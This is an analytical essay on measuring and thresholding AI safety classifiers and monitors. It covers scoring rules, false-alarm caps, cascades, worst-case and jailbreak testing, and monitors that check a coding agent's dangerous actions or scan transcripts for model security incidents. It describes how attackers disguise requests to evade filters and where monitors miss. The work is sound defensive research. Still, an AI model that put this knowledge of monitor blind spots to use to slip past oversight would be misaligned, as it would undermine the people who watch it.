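The main argument for training with a scoring rule that includes the costs is that a limited model cannot estimate every probability accurately, but it may still be able to separate the cases above one threshold from those below it. Buja and colleagues use the term *tailoring* for concentrating the rule's weight function around the threshold that the operator will use. Each threshold may need a different fit, so under a mixture of thresholds the best single model can do no better than a set of models, each fitted for one threshold.

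They illustrate this with an artificial example from Hand and Vinciotti (2003), in which a spiral ramp rises around one corner of a square floor. Each point on the floor is a case, and the height of the ramp above it is the probability that the case is positive. A straight line through that corner separates the cases above any given probability from those below it, but the line's direction depends on the probability.

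Logistic regression, a standard linear model, can produce only parallel boundaries for different thresholds, so it cannot match them all when the true boundaries are not parallel. When Buja and colleagues fitted it to 4,000 simulated cases with log loss, the estimated boundary for 30% was nearly parallel to the true boundary for 50%. Fitting the same kind of model with a weight function concentrated around 0.3 produced a boundary close to the true one for 30%. The tailored fit lost accuracy at other thresholds, but that would not matter to an operator with a fixed threshold of 30%.

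The benefit was smaller on real data. The team used 724 cases from a well-known diabetes dataset and split them at random 400 times into training and test sets. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on half of the splits and a version tailored to a threshold of 0.9 on the other half. The tailored version had significantly lower costs at a threshold of 0.95, a borderline advantage at 0.9, and slightly worse results at 0.5. At 0.95 a false alarm costs 19 times as much as a miss, so the experiment tested mildly unequal costs, and in the opposite direction from a safety classifier, where a miss costs more.

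Elliott and colleagues studied how much the choice of scoring rule can change decisions when a model cannot represent the true probabilities. They fitted overly simple models to a million simulated observations from each of four processes. In one process with strong symmetry, the scoring rule made practically no difference. In another, replacing log loss with an asymmetric rule changed 5% of decisions at a threshold of 0.6 and 12% at 0.7. These percentages measure how often decisions changed, not how much they improved.

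When the model is correct, log loss uses the data more efficiently than other rules, including those tailored to the costs. Elliott and colleagues therefore advise weighing the efficiency lost by tailoring against the gain when the model is wrong. The lost efficiency matters more when harmful examples are scarce, since the estimates are already noisy.

Optimization can get harder too. Log loss is convex for a linear model with the usual conversion from log odds to probabilities, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Concentrated weight functions lose this guarantee, and so does the Brier score. Buja and colleagues argue that the fits can still be fairly stable if the model's scores are too high below the threshold and too low above it. A developer can encourage this pattern by shrinking all the coefficients except the intercept. Log loss isn't guaranteed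 to be convex for large neural networks either, so this drawback matters less for them.

Buja and colleagues expect tailoring the scoring rule to the costs to help most with restrictive models, such as linear ones, and less with flexible ones. The case for tailoring is therefore stronger for a linear probe on a model's activations, which is a logistic regression, than for a large guard model, which has far more capacity. The team also expected little benefit for decision trees, which are flexible, but found tailoring useful when only extreme probabilities, such as those near one, were of interest. Rare catastrophes involve the opposite extreme, where probabilities are near zero.

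### Choosing the weights for evaluation

Weight functions are also useful for comparing finished classifiers, where neither efficiency nor convexity matters. The statistician David Hand proposed the *H-measure* in 2009 as an alternative to the AUROC. The H-measure averages the cost-weighted error over a chosen distribution of thresholds, divides by the largest possible value, and subtracts the result from one, so good classifiers score close to 1 (*Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time*, 2021).

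Hand objected that the AUROC hides an odd choice of weights. For a calibrated classifier, the AUROC is equivalent to an average cost with thresholds that follow the distribution of the classifier's own scores. It therefore evaluates two classifiers for the same task under different distributions of cost ratios. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) calls this nonsensical, because the relative severity of the two kinds of error depends on the problem and must be the same for every classifier.

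In the worked example, one exchange in a million is catastrophic, so a calibrated classifier's average score is one in a million. At most a tenth of exchanges can then score above one in 100,000. The AUROC therefore implicitly puts at least 90% of its weight on cost ratios of about 100,000 or more, whether or not the operator considers them plausible.

The H-measure's usual default is no better suited to rare catastrophes. When nothing is known about the costs, Hand recommended a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at one half. It puts only 0.0003% of its weight on thresholds below 0.001, about 330 times less than the Brier score does. Later proposals move the peak but still need a value for the spread. Flores and colleagues note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that Hand and a coauthor suggested a fixed default for this value. With that default and a peak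 at 0.001, only about 0.2% of the weight falls below 0.001. A user could specify a much narrower distribution, but Flores and colleagues argue that most practitioners have little intuition for the parameter that controls the spread.

In *A Consequentialist Critique*, Flores and colleagues recommend setting a lower and an upper bound on the threshold instead. Acting below the lower bound would do more harm than any realistic benefit could justify, and nobody would insist on more certainty than the upper bound before acting. Their bounded scores use the clipping method and average the cost-weighted error between the bounds. The average can be uniform in the threshold, as in the Brier score, or in its log odds, as in log loss.

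Limiting the Brier score to a range of decision thresholds can change which classifier scores better. In a simulated medical example from a 2017 critique of the score, 20% of patients have the condition. A highly sensitive test scores 0.41, while declaring every patient healthy, the equivalent of a filter that never flags anything, scores 0.20 (lower is better). But at a threshold of 5%, the sensitive test gives the largest benefit of any option in the comparison, and declaring everyone healthy gives none. When Flores and colleagues reproduced the example and limited the Brier score to thresholds between 5% and 20%, the sensitive test scored better, at 0.12 compared with 0.35 for declaring everyone healthy.

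The same thing happened with real data on breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose estimated risk is high enough, but recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%, which correspond to values of R between about 59 and 32. The team compared two logistic regressions with two versions of XGBoost, a tree-based method, and modified one of the XGBoost versions to use an internal threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, the modified version was the worst of the four, with a log loss of 0.193 against about 0.156 for the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, at 0.0123 against 0.0153. This ranking held when the team moved the bounds moderately, but it reversed when they widened the range to include much higher thresholds.

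Such scores are rare in practice. In the same team's survey of 2024 conference papers, fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule to evaluate a binary classifier. At the health conference in the survey, 78.8% of the papers with binary classifiers reported the AUROC and 33.6% reported accuracy.

For cases where the base rate is less certain than the costs, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* fixes the cost ratio and averages over a range of base rates. Flores and colleagues adjust the classifier's odds for each base rate, as in the label-shift formula, and weight the base rates uniformly in log odds. If a safety team believed that between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million exchanges were catastrophic, base rates above and below one in a million would get equal total weight. Doubling the base rate has the same effect on decisions as halving the threshold odds, so the average reduces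 to a clipped log loss with the cost ratio built into the adjustment.

The method also measures poor ranking and poor calibration on one scale. The team tried it on predictions of death in intensive care. The model's AUROC was higher for African American patients than for white patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The AUROC alone would not have shown the miscalibration. The public sample was too small to support conclusions about the full dataset, so the result is best taken as a demonstration of the method.

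### Cost curves and the hidden choice of unit

A *cost curve* plots a classifier's total cost against the cost ratio or threshold. Weather forecasters drew plots of this kind in the 1950s. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, connect such curves to proper scoring rules through the same cost-weighted errors. The daily costs of filters A and B in false alarms, 10,000 + 0.5R and 1,000 + 2R, are straight lines. Multiplying each cost by *c* = 1/(1 + R) converts it to the scale on which a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*:

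| R | A, in false alarms | B, in false alarms | A, costs *c* and 1 − *c* | B, costs *c* and 1 − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,500 | 3,000 | 10.49 | 3.00 |
| 3,000 | 11,500 | 7,000 | 3.83 | 2.33 |
| 6,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 10,000 | 15,000 | 21,000 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| 30,000 | 25,000 | 61,000 | 0.83 | 2.03 |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 201,000 | 0.60 | 2.01 |

At each R, both scales favor the same filter: B below the break-even point of 6,000 and A above it. An operator who is unsure of R might average over the whole range on a log scale, so that the step from 1,000 to 10,000 counts as much as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. The averages are:

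| Unit | Filter A | Filter B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false alarm | about 20,700 | about 44,000 | A |
| Costs scaled to *c* and 1 − *c* | about 2.6 | about 2.2 | B |

The filters, the traffic and the distribution of R are the same in both rows, yet the winner changes.

The average value of R shows the cause most clearly. On this log scale, it is (100,000 − 1,000)/ln 100, or about 21,500. Measured in false alarms, A's average cost is 10,000 + 0.5 × 21,500, and B's is 1,000 + 2 × 21,500. With costs scaled to *c* and 1 − *c*, a false alarm costs 0.000215 on average and a miss almost exactly 1, which gives the same ranking as a single R of about 4,650. The break-even point is 6,000, so the first scaling favors A and the second favors B.

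The choice of cost unit therefore affects how much weight each cost ratio R gets. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) writes the total cost in the H-measure with a separate factor *b*, the cost of one false alarm plus the cost of one miss. Scaling the costs to *c* and 1 − *c* keeps *b* at 1 for every R. Measuring costs in false alarms makes *b* equal to 1 + R, so the top of the range of R counts about 100 times as much as the bottom. This changes the weight function from 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) to 1/(*c*²(1 − *c*)).

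The range-only log loss includes the *c* and 1 − *c* scaling. If each filter gives flagged exchanges a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, A's total loss for the day is 12.2 and B's is 10.2. Dividing these totals by ln 100 gives 2.6 and 2.2 again. A team that adopted this rule because it looked neutral would have chosen filter B without discussing the choice.

The better unit depends on which cost is uncertain. In *A Consequentialist Critique*, Flores and colleagues hold the harm from a miss fixed and let the cost of acting vary. This suits their medical examples, where patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. A safety team may instead have a fair idea of what a wrongly blocked request costs but very little idea of how bad a catastrophe would be. Counting in false alarms fits that uncertainty better, and it favors filter A.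 In their clinical paper, Flores and colleagues list this problem as an open question and note that different ways of writing the costs agree at any fixed ratio but change what "uniform uncertainty" means.

The straight lines also assume that each filter keeps the same threshold whatever the value of R. If A and B were two thresholds on the same classifier, the operator could use B when R is below 6,000 and A when it is above. The average cost would then fall to about 18,900 false alarms, or about 1.6 on the other scale. A proper scoring rule assumes this kind of adjustment, because each operator in the mixture applies their own threshold to the scores. It is therefore a fair test of a classifier whose users will set their own thresholds, but it can overstate the performance of one that will run at a single fixed threshold.

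Measuring losses in false alarms makes the result depend heavily on the highest R in the range. About half of the average R of 21,500 comes from values above 50,500, which make up only 15% of the range on a log scale. If the operator lowered the top of the range from 100,000 to 10,000, filter B would have the lower loss in both units, at about 8,800 false alarms against 12,000 for A. An operator who cannot settle on one value of R still has to decide the largest value to include.

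## The case for a fixed budget of false alarms

A team that cannot agree on R may still know how many false alarms it can tolerate. Users give up on a service that refuses too many ordinary requests, and reviewers can read only so many flagged exchanges a day. Supporters of a false-alarm budget therefore don't put a number on the harm of a catastrophe. They cap the false-positive rate and pick the classifier and threshold with the highest recall under the cap.

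In the worked example, filter A is the better choice under a false-alarm cap of 0.1%, and filter B is better under a cap of 0.01%. Choosing this way doesn't require anyone to decide whether a missed catastrophe is as bad as 1,000 false alarms or 100,000.

### The best rule under a cap

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found the best possible rule for this problem while working on hypothesis testing. The rule uses the *likelihood ratio* *g*(*x*)/*h*(*x*), where *g*(*x*) is how common an exchange *x* is among harmful exchanges and *h*(*x*) is how common it is among harmless ones. It flags exchanges in descending order of likelihood ratio until the false-positive rate reaches α. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that no other rule with a false-positive rate of at most α has higher recall.

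Suppose exchanges come in four kinds:

| Kind of exchange | Share of harmful | Share of harmless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit requests | 60% | 0.01% | 6,000 |
| Disguised requests | 25% | 0.05% | 500 |
| Ambiguous technical questions | 10% | 0.10% | 100 |
| Everything else | 5% | 99.84% | 0.05 |

With a cap of 0.1%, the best filter flags all the explicit and disguised requests, which uses 0.06 percentage points of the cap. It uses the other 0.04 points to flag a random 40% of the ambiguous questions, for a total recall of 89%. Using the whole cap on ambiguous questions would give a recall of 10%.

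The proof is short. Let *k* be the likelihood ratio at which the cap runs out (100 in this example). The lemma's rule always flags when *g*(*x*) is greater than *kh*(*x*) and never flags when it is smaller. Wherever another rule makes a different choice, it therefore loses on the quantity *g*(*x*) − *kh*(*x*), or at best breaks even. Adding up over all exchanges gives

recall of the lemma's rule − recall of the other rule ≥ *k* × (α − false-positive rate of the other rule).

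The right side cannot be negative if the other rule respects the cap.

The odds that an exchange is harmful are its likelihood ratio times the base-rate odds, so ranking by likelihood ratio is the same as ranking by probability of harm. A developer with a fixed budget of false alarms therefore wants the same ranking as one who decides how many false alarms a miss is worth, and they differ only in where they set the cutoff. With a budget, however, the scores need not be calibrated, because only their order matters, and the developer can set the cutoff without knowing the base rate.

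### Making the cap hold

To set the threshold, a developer scores harmless exchanges that were not used in training. If 10 of 10,000 exchanges score above the threshold, the sample meets a cap of 0.1%, but because samples vary, a threshold chosen this way would have a true false-positive rate above the cap about 58% of the time.

A safer method leaves fewer exchanges above the threshold. If *n* is the number of harmless exchanges, the developer leaves *m* of them above it, where *m* is the largest number for which

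P(Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *m*) ≤ 5%.

The left side is the chance of seeing *m* or fewer false alarms if the true rate were exactly α. It is also the chance that the chosen threshold breaks the cap, provided the sample is random and no two scores tie. For a cap of 0.1%:

| Harmless exchanges in the sample | Left above the threshold | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
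| 100,000 | 83 | 0.083% |
| 1,000,000 | 947 | 0.095% |

With fewer than 2,995 exchanges, no threshold based on the sample gives this assurance. A cap of 0.01% requires at least 29,956.

These numbers are easy to reach because harmless data is plentiful. When harm is rare enough, ordinary traffic can serve as the harmless data. At a base rate of one in a million, a random sample of 100,000 exchanges has less than a one in ten chance of containing a catastrophe. If the sample did contain one with a high score, the threshold would be stricter than necessary. False alarms would still stay under the cap, but recall would be somewhat lower.

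The guarantee holds only for traffic that resembles the sample. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers set thresholds so that each of two filters flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's own traffic, one filter refused 0.073% of exchanges and the other 0.038%. Both rates were below the target only by luck. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes using short prompts, and one design flagged 1.12% of harmless short prompts but 82.14% of harmless prompts that were hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

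### Measuring only the range that matters

The *ROC curve* plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The AUROC is the area under this curve, which equals the average recall over false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 0.1% get a thousandth of the weight in that average. Half the weight goes to rates above 50%, where a filter would block most of the harmless traffic.

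A classifier with a higher AUROC can catch far fewer harmful cases when the false-positive rate is capped. Suppose classifier C ranks 70% of harmful cases above every harmless one and scatters the rest at random among the harmless ones. Classifier D's recall rises linearly to 98% at a false-positive rate of 2%, then linearly to 100%. D has the higher AUROC, at 0.98 against 0.85, but with the false-positive rate capped at 0.1%, it catches only 4.9% of harmful cases while C catches 70%.

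The *partial area* under the ROC curve stops at the cap:

partial area = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>α</sup> *r*(*f*) d*f*,

where *r*(*f*) is the recall at false-positive rate *f*. Dividing by α gives the average recall over the rates that the operator would accept, which is about 70% for C and 2.5% for D.

An operator who has settled on a cap and will use all of it should compare recall at that cap, because the partial area also includes stricter thresholds that the operator would not choose. The partial area is more useful while the cap is still under discussion, and it varies less from sample to sample because it depends on more than one point of the curve.

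### Filters with a cap

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* system had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer, so it needed two thresholds. The researchers tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- On multi-turn WildChat conversations, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model.
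- On single-turn WildChat queries, it could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, it could rise by at most 5 points.

Picking the best of many pairs tends to make the measured rates look better than they are, so a fresh sample is important. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone.

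An earlier prototype that prioritized robustness without limiting false alarms refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The later system avoided this partly through better training data, including a much longer list of permitted topics, and partly through new thresholds. Even then, the rise in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole, and a cap on the overall average would not prevent this.

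A false-alarm budget doesn't require a special training loss. The team trained the classifier for answers with ordinary cross-entropy at each token, plus a term for predicting the next token, and used the budget only to choose the thresholds. In practice, developers often train with a standard loss and apply the false-alarm cap afterward.

### Cascades

In a *cascade*, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more, which makes the final decision. Anthropic compares this to referring a request to a manager. The first stage can have many false positives because a referral does not refuse the user anything.

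If the first stage of a cascade passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and 10% of harmless ones, and the second stage flags 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.5% of the harmless ones, then the cascade has a recall of 85.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The false-positive rates of the two stages multiply, so a cascade can meet a tight cap on false alarms. Their recalls also multiply, because the second stage can't catch a harmful exchange that the first stage missed.

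*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two cascades. In the first, a small language model screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a second classifier that used roughly three times as much compute. If screening an exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the average exchange takes 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the paper's figure. The researchers chose a loose first threshold that flagged the vast majority of their internal attack examples. They set the second threshold so that the second classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone. The refusal rate on production traffic was 0.036%.

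The later, production-grade system replaced the small language model with a linear probe, which needs much less compute. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the second stage averaged the probe's score with a fine-tuned language model's. The team ran the system for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In the worked example, that would mean 550,000 escalations and 5,000 flags a day. Of the paper's systems, this one was the hardest for human attackers to break.

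Google DeepMind set no cap. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes with cross-entropy, like the Anthropic team, but the error weights they used to choose thresholds act as a price and leave the false-positive rate free to land wherever that price puts it. The probe they selected had these error rates, compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job:

| Test set | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
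|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long harmless coding prompts | False alarm | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | False alarm | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long prompts with an attack inside | Miss | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Miss | 26.25% | 13.51% |

An operator with a strict 0.1% cap on false alarms in coding traffic could not use this probe at this threshold. The team also built cascades in which the probe decides the cases it scores very high or very low and refers the uncertain ones to a language model. Referring about 8% of cases gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. This design saves computing, but the language model never checks the exchanges that the probe scores very high, so every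 false alarm among them counts against the budget.

A monitor can have a looser cap on false alarms than a filter, since nobody is refused when it raises a flag. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. Following a short added instruction, Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

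At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier and leave out attacks that fool both, so recall on real misuse could be lower. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because some apparent false alarms may be real misuse that the other classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In the worked example, a 1% rate would produce 100,000 false alarms a day, far too many to read without the urgency score.

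### Watching an AI's own actions

A false-alarm budget is harder to apply to monitors that give only a verdict. Yang and colleagues asked the monitors in AutoMonitor-Bench for a yes-or-no answer, so there is no threshold to adjust and each monitor has one operating point per prompt. The open-source monitors had consistently higher miss rates than the proprietary ones, but without scores there is no way to compare their recall at an equal false-alarm rate. A team that wants to enforce a budget needs a monitor that outputs a score, or several prompts of varying strictness.

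Anthropic uses the second option in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. A quick first stage is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material at length.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
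|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. A false alarm does little harm here, because the agent usually tries another way. But a person has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

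When misconduct is very rare, even a cascade can leave too many transcripts for people to review. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training for security incidents involving models with internet access. A first scan for signs such as public IP addresses escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. At one minute per transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 77 working years. The search again found the four incidents the company already knew about.

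### How many alarms people can handle

People also pay less attention as alarms accumulate. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through, a prompt showed them a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

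The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the 13.6% may be too pessimistic. The decline within a session is harder to explain this way. It suggests that each extra false alarm makes people worse at catching real ones, an effect that a constant R cannot capture.

A fixed number of reviewers has a similar effect. Suppose filters A and B become monitors, and reviewers can read 1,000 flags a day and always recognize a catastrophe. Filter A produces about 10,010 flags a day. If reviewers pick from them at random, they find 0.95 catastrophes a day on average. Filter B produces about 1,008 flags a day, and they find 7.9. Filter A has the higher recall, but reviewers don't read most of the catastrophes it flags. Reading A's flags from the highest score down would help, and amounts to raising its threshold until the flags fit the budget.

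### The price inside a budget

The main objection is that a budget does not avoid the cost ratio. It only hides it. Let *b* be the base rate. Counting in false alarms, the average cost per exchange at false-positive rate *f* is

(1 − *b*)*f* + *b*R(1 − *r*(*f*)).

Raising *f* slightly adds false alarms at a rate of 1 − *b* and prevents misses worth *b*R*r*′(*f*), where *r*′(*f*) is the slope of the ROC curve. At the cheapest point on the curve, the two are equal, so

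R = (1 − *b*)/(*b* × *r*′(*f*)).

Anyone who keeps to a fixed cap acts as if this were their R. For the ideal rule, the slope is the likelihood ratio at the threshold. In the example with four kinds of exchange, flagging reaches the 0.1% cap partway through the ambiguous questions, where the likelihood ratio is 100. With a base rate of one in a million, the implied R is 999,999/100, or about 10,000. Flagging the remaining 60% of those questions would add 6,000 false alarms and 0.6 catches a day, or 10,000 false alarms per extra catch. An operator who believes that a catastrophe is as bad as a million refused requests has no good reason to leave those questions unflagged.

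The implied weight on a miss, R, also changes when it shouldn't. If catastrophic requests become ten times as common and the false-alarm budget stays the same, the implied R falls from 10,000 to 1,000, although each catastrophe is as bad as before. An operator with a fixed R would flag more requests during a wave of attacks, whereas a fixed budget keeps the number of false alarms steady and allows more misses.

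Better classifiers create the opposite problem. If a new model reached 99.9% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.02%, maximizing recall under a 0.1% cap would still use the other 8,000 daily false alarms to pursue the last 0.1% of catastrophes. This would catch at most one more catastrophe every 100 days, with at least 800,000 more false alarms for each extra catch.

Published operating points are usually too few to give a slope, but two of them give a range. Using both stages of the auto mode classifier gives up 10.4 points of recall to avoid 8.1 points of false alarms, which makes sense only if R is below a certain value. Using the classifier at all makes sense only if R is above another. Both limits depend on how often the actions it checks are dangerous:

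| Share of actions that are dangerous | Lowest R | Highest R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 | 780 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 48 | 7,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 480 | 78,000 |

These figures depend on the miss rate measured on the 52 real cases being accurate, and they leave out computing costs. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the chosen design suits someone who would accept at most 780 needless retries to stop one more dangerous action. That limit is reasonable when the danger is a deleted branch but would be far too low when it is the destruction of a company's production systems. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

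### What an operator can check

Defenders of budgets can accept this algebra and reply that people will notice an error in a budget, unlike an error in a cost. When harm is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the share of traffic flagged is a close upper estimate of the false-positive rate, and the operator can measure that share without labeling anything. With 10 million exchanges a day and a 0.1% rate, the daily number of flags varies by about 100 through chance alone. A drift to 0.11% adds 1,000 flags and would be obvious within a day. A team could make no comparable observation to learn that its R should have been 50,000 instead of 5,000. Calculating the implied R also requires a base rate and a slope, both of which depend on catastrophic cases that the operator has hardly ever seen.

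This reply is strongest when the limit is real. If reviewers can read only 1,000 flags a day, the team did not choose the implied R. It is what economists call a shadow price, and it describes what one more reviewer would be worth. A cap on refusals is a choice, since a company could refuse 0.2% of requests instead of 0.1%. Anthropic accepted far more than that when it launched Fable 5 with its broad biology filter. The cap reflects a judgment about users' patience and the harm at stake, and calculating the implied R helps check whether anyone would defend that judgment.

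A cap on false alarms also doesn't reveal when a filter has stopped working, because a filter that flags nothing never exceeds the cap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing the company's August 2026 risk report, says the filters did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there were no false refusals on that traffic during the period. Checking the number of flags against an expected minimum, or regularly planting test attacks, would have exposed the fault. An operator who relies on a cap needs at least one of these checks.

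## The case for judging a filter by its worst case

Recall under a cap is an average over a set of harmful exchanges, and an attacker can pick exchanges that the set barely covers. In the example with four kinds of exchange, the best filter under a 0.1% cap had a recall of 89%, but it flagged nothing that looked like everyday traffic. An attacker whose explicit requests are blocked can learn to make them look like everyday traffic and then get through every time. If most attackers do this, the filter will catch far less than 89% of attacks.

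Supporters of worst-case testing therefore judge a filter by the harmful exchanges it handles worst.

### Never failing even once

*Learning with catastrophes* (2016), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, sets out a simple model of this view. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody would accept it happening even once. In the model, an AI system works through a series of episodes and earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each. During training, developers can ask an *oracle*, such as a human reviewer, whether the record of any real or invented episode is catastrophic, but in deployment there is no time to ask. The system's performance has two measures, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none happens.

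This differs from setting a very large R. Compare the two kinds of loss:

expected loss = Σ *P*(*x*) ℓ(*x*), summed over all exchanges *x*,

worst-case loss = the largest ℓ(*x*) for any *x* in *S*.

Here ℓ(*x*) is the loss on exchange *x*, *P*(*x*) is how often *x* occurs in the test data, and *S* is the set of exchanges that an attacker could send. If a miss has a loss of 1, a single missed harmful exchange in *S* makes the worst-case loss 1. Raising R increases the loss from each miss in the test data, but a miss outside that data still adds nothing to the expected loss.

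Very large losses also weaken the usual mathematical guarantees. *Online learning 3: Adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* notes that standard models of online learning, in which a system learns from one decision at a time, often allow a shortfall proportional to the gap between the best and worst outcomes. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the allowed shortfall is so large that the guarantee is of little use.

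Christiano's ideal training method searches every possible environment for one in which the system causes a catastrophe. The developer adds the resulting episode to the training data with a reward of −1, retrains, and repeats the search until it finds no more catastrophes. The process provably ends if the learner is competent, but the search takes exponential time. *Adversarial training* replaces the exhaustive search with a person or another AI system that looks for failures for the developer to train on. Christiano saw serious problems with this method and did not expect it to work on its own.

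*Distributionally robust optimization* is a compromise between average loss and worst-case loss. It minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) do this by adding worst-case changes to the training examples, which provably gives moderate robustness when the loss is smooth. The guarantee covers only distributions within the chosen distance, and harmful requests in entirely new wording may fall outside it.

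### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose a filter has 99% recall and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that the filter catches all of them is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require 99.99% recall.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and a 99% catch rate can describe two very different filters. One has a 1% chance of missing each attempt. The other always catches 99% of attack methods and never catches the rest. An attacker who needs ten answers would need about 1,000 attempts on average against the first filter, but only ten against the second after finding a method that works.

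The unit of scoring also affects the choice between filters A and B. If the ten catastrophic exchanges a day come from ten unrelated people, A misses 0.5 of them on average and B misses 2. If they all come from one attacker's campaign, which needs only one success, and the attempts are independent, A fails to stop the campaign on 40% of days and B on 89%. Switching from B to A adds 9,000 false alarms a day in either case. That is 6,000 false alarms per missed exchange prevented, or about 18,300 per successful campaign prevented. An operator who sets R therefore has to decide whether it applies to missed exchanges or successful campaigns.

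Scoring by user can help the defender. If the operator bans an account at its third flag, an attacker facing 99% recall has a 3% chance of getting anything through before the ban. Anthropic suggests a milder response, investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. But attackers can open new accounts, and false alarms accumulate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a user with 1,000 harmless exchanges has a 63% chance of at least one flag and an 8% chance of three or more. The risk is higher for a chemist or security engineer whose ordinary work resembles an attack.

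*Constitutional Classifiers* focuses on *universal* jailbreaks, which reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field, because a non-expert building a weapon would need help with many steps. A simple model in the paper gives each step a 95% chance of success with full help and 50% with half the detail. It assumes, based on the most successful tester, that an attacker gets full help on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. Under these assumptions, the filter makes a 50-step project about 100,000 times less likely to succeed, but a five-step project would still be about a third as likely to succeed as it would be without the filter. The model treats the steps as independent, although a real attacker could ask again after a mistake.

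The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's testers had to find one jailbreak for all ten questions, since an attack that worked on some of them would also have revealed worrying gaps. Scoring testers instead of individual reports also changes the result. Under the strictest standard for a detailed answer, no single report succeeded on more than five questions, but the best tester reached six across several reports.

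### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022 the AI safety organization Redwood Research tried to build a filter that never failed, in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any new sentence that introduced or worsened a physical injury. The system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one.

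The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 labeled examples and then ran three rounds of adversarial training. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a software tool built for the task.

A false alarm only meant drawing another sentence, so the team could set a very strict threshold. They chose the lowest threshold at which readers still found the stories about as good as unfiltered ones. The filter then rejected any sentence scoring above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of all harmless sentences.

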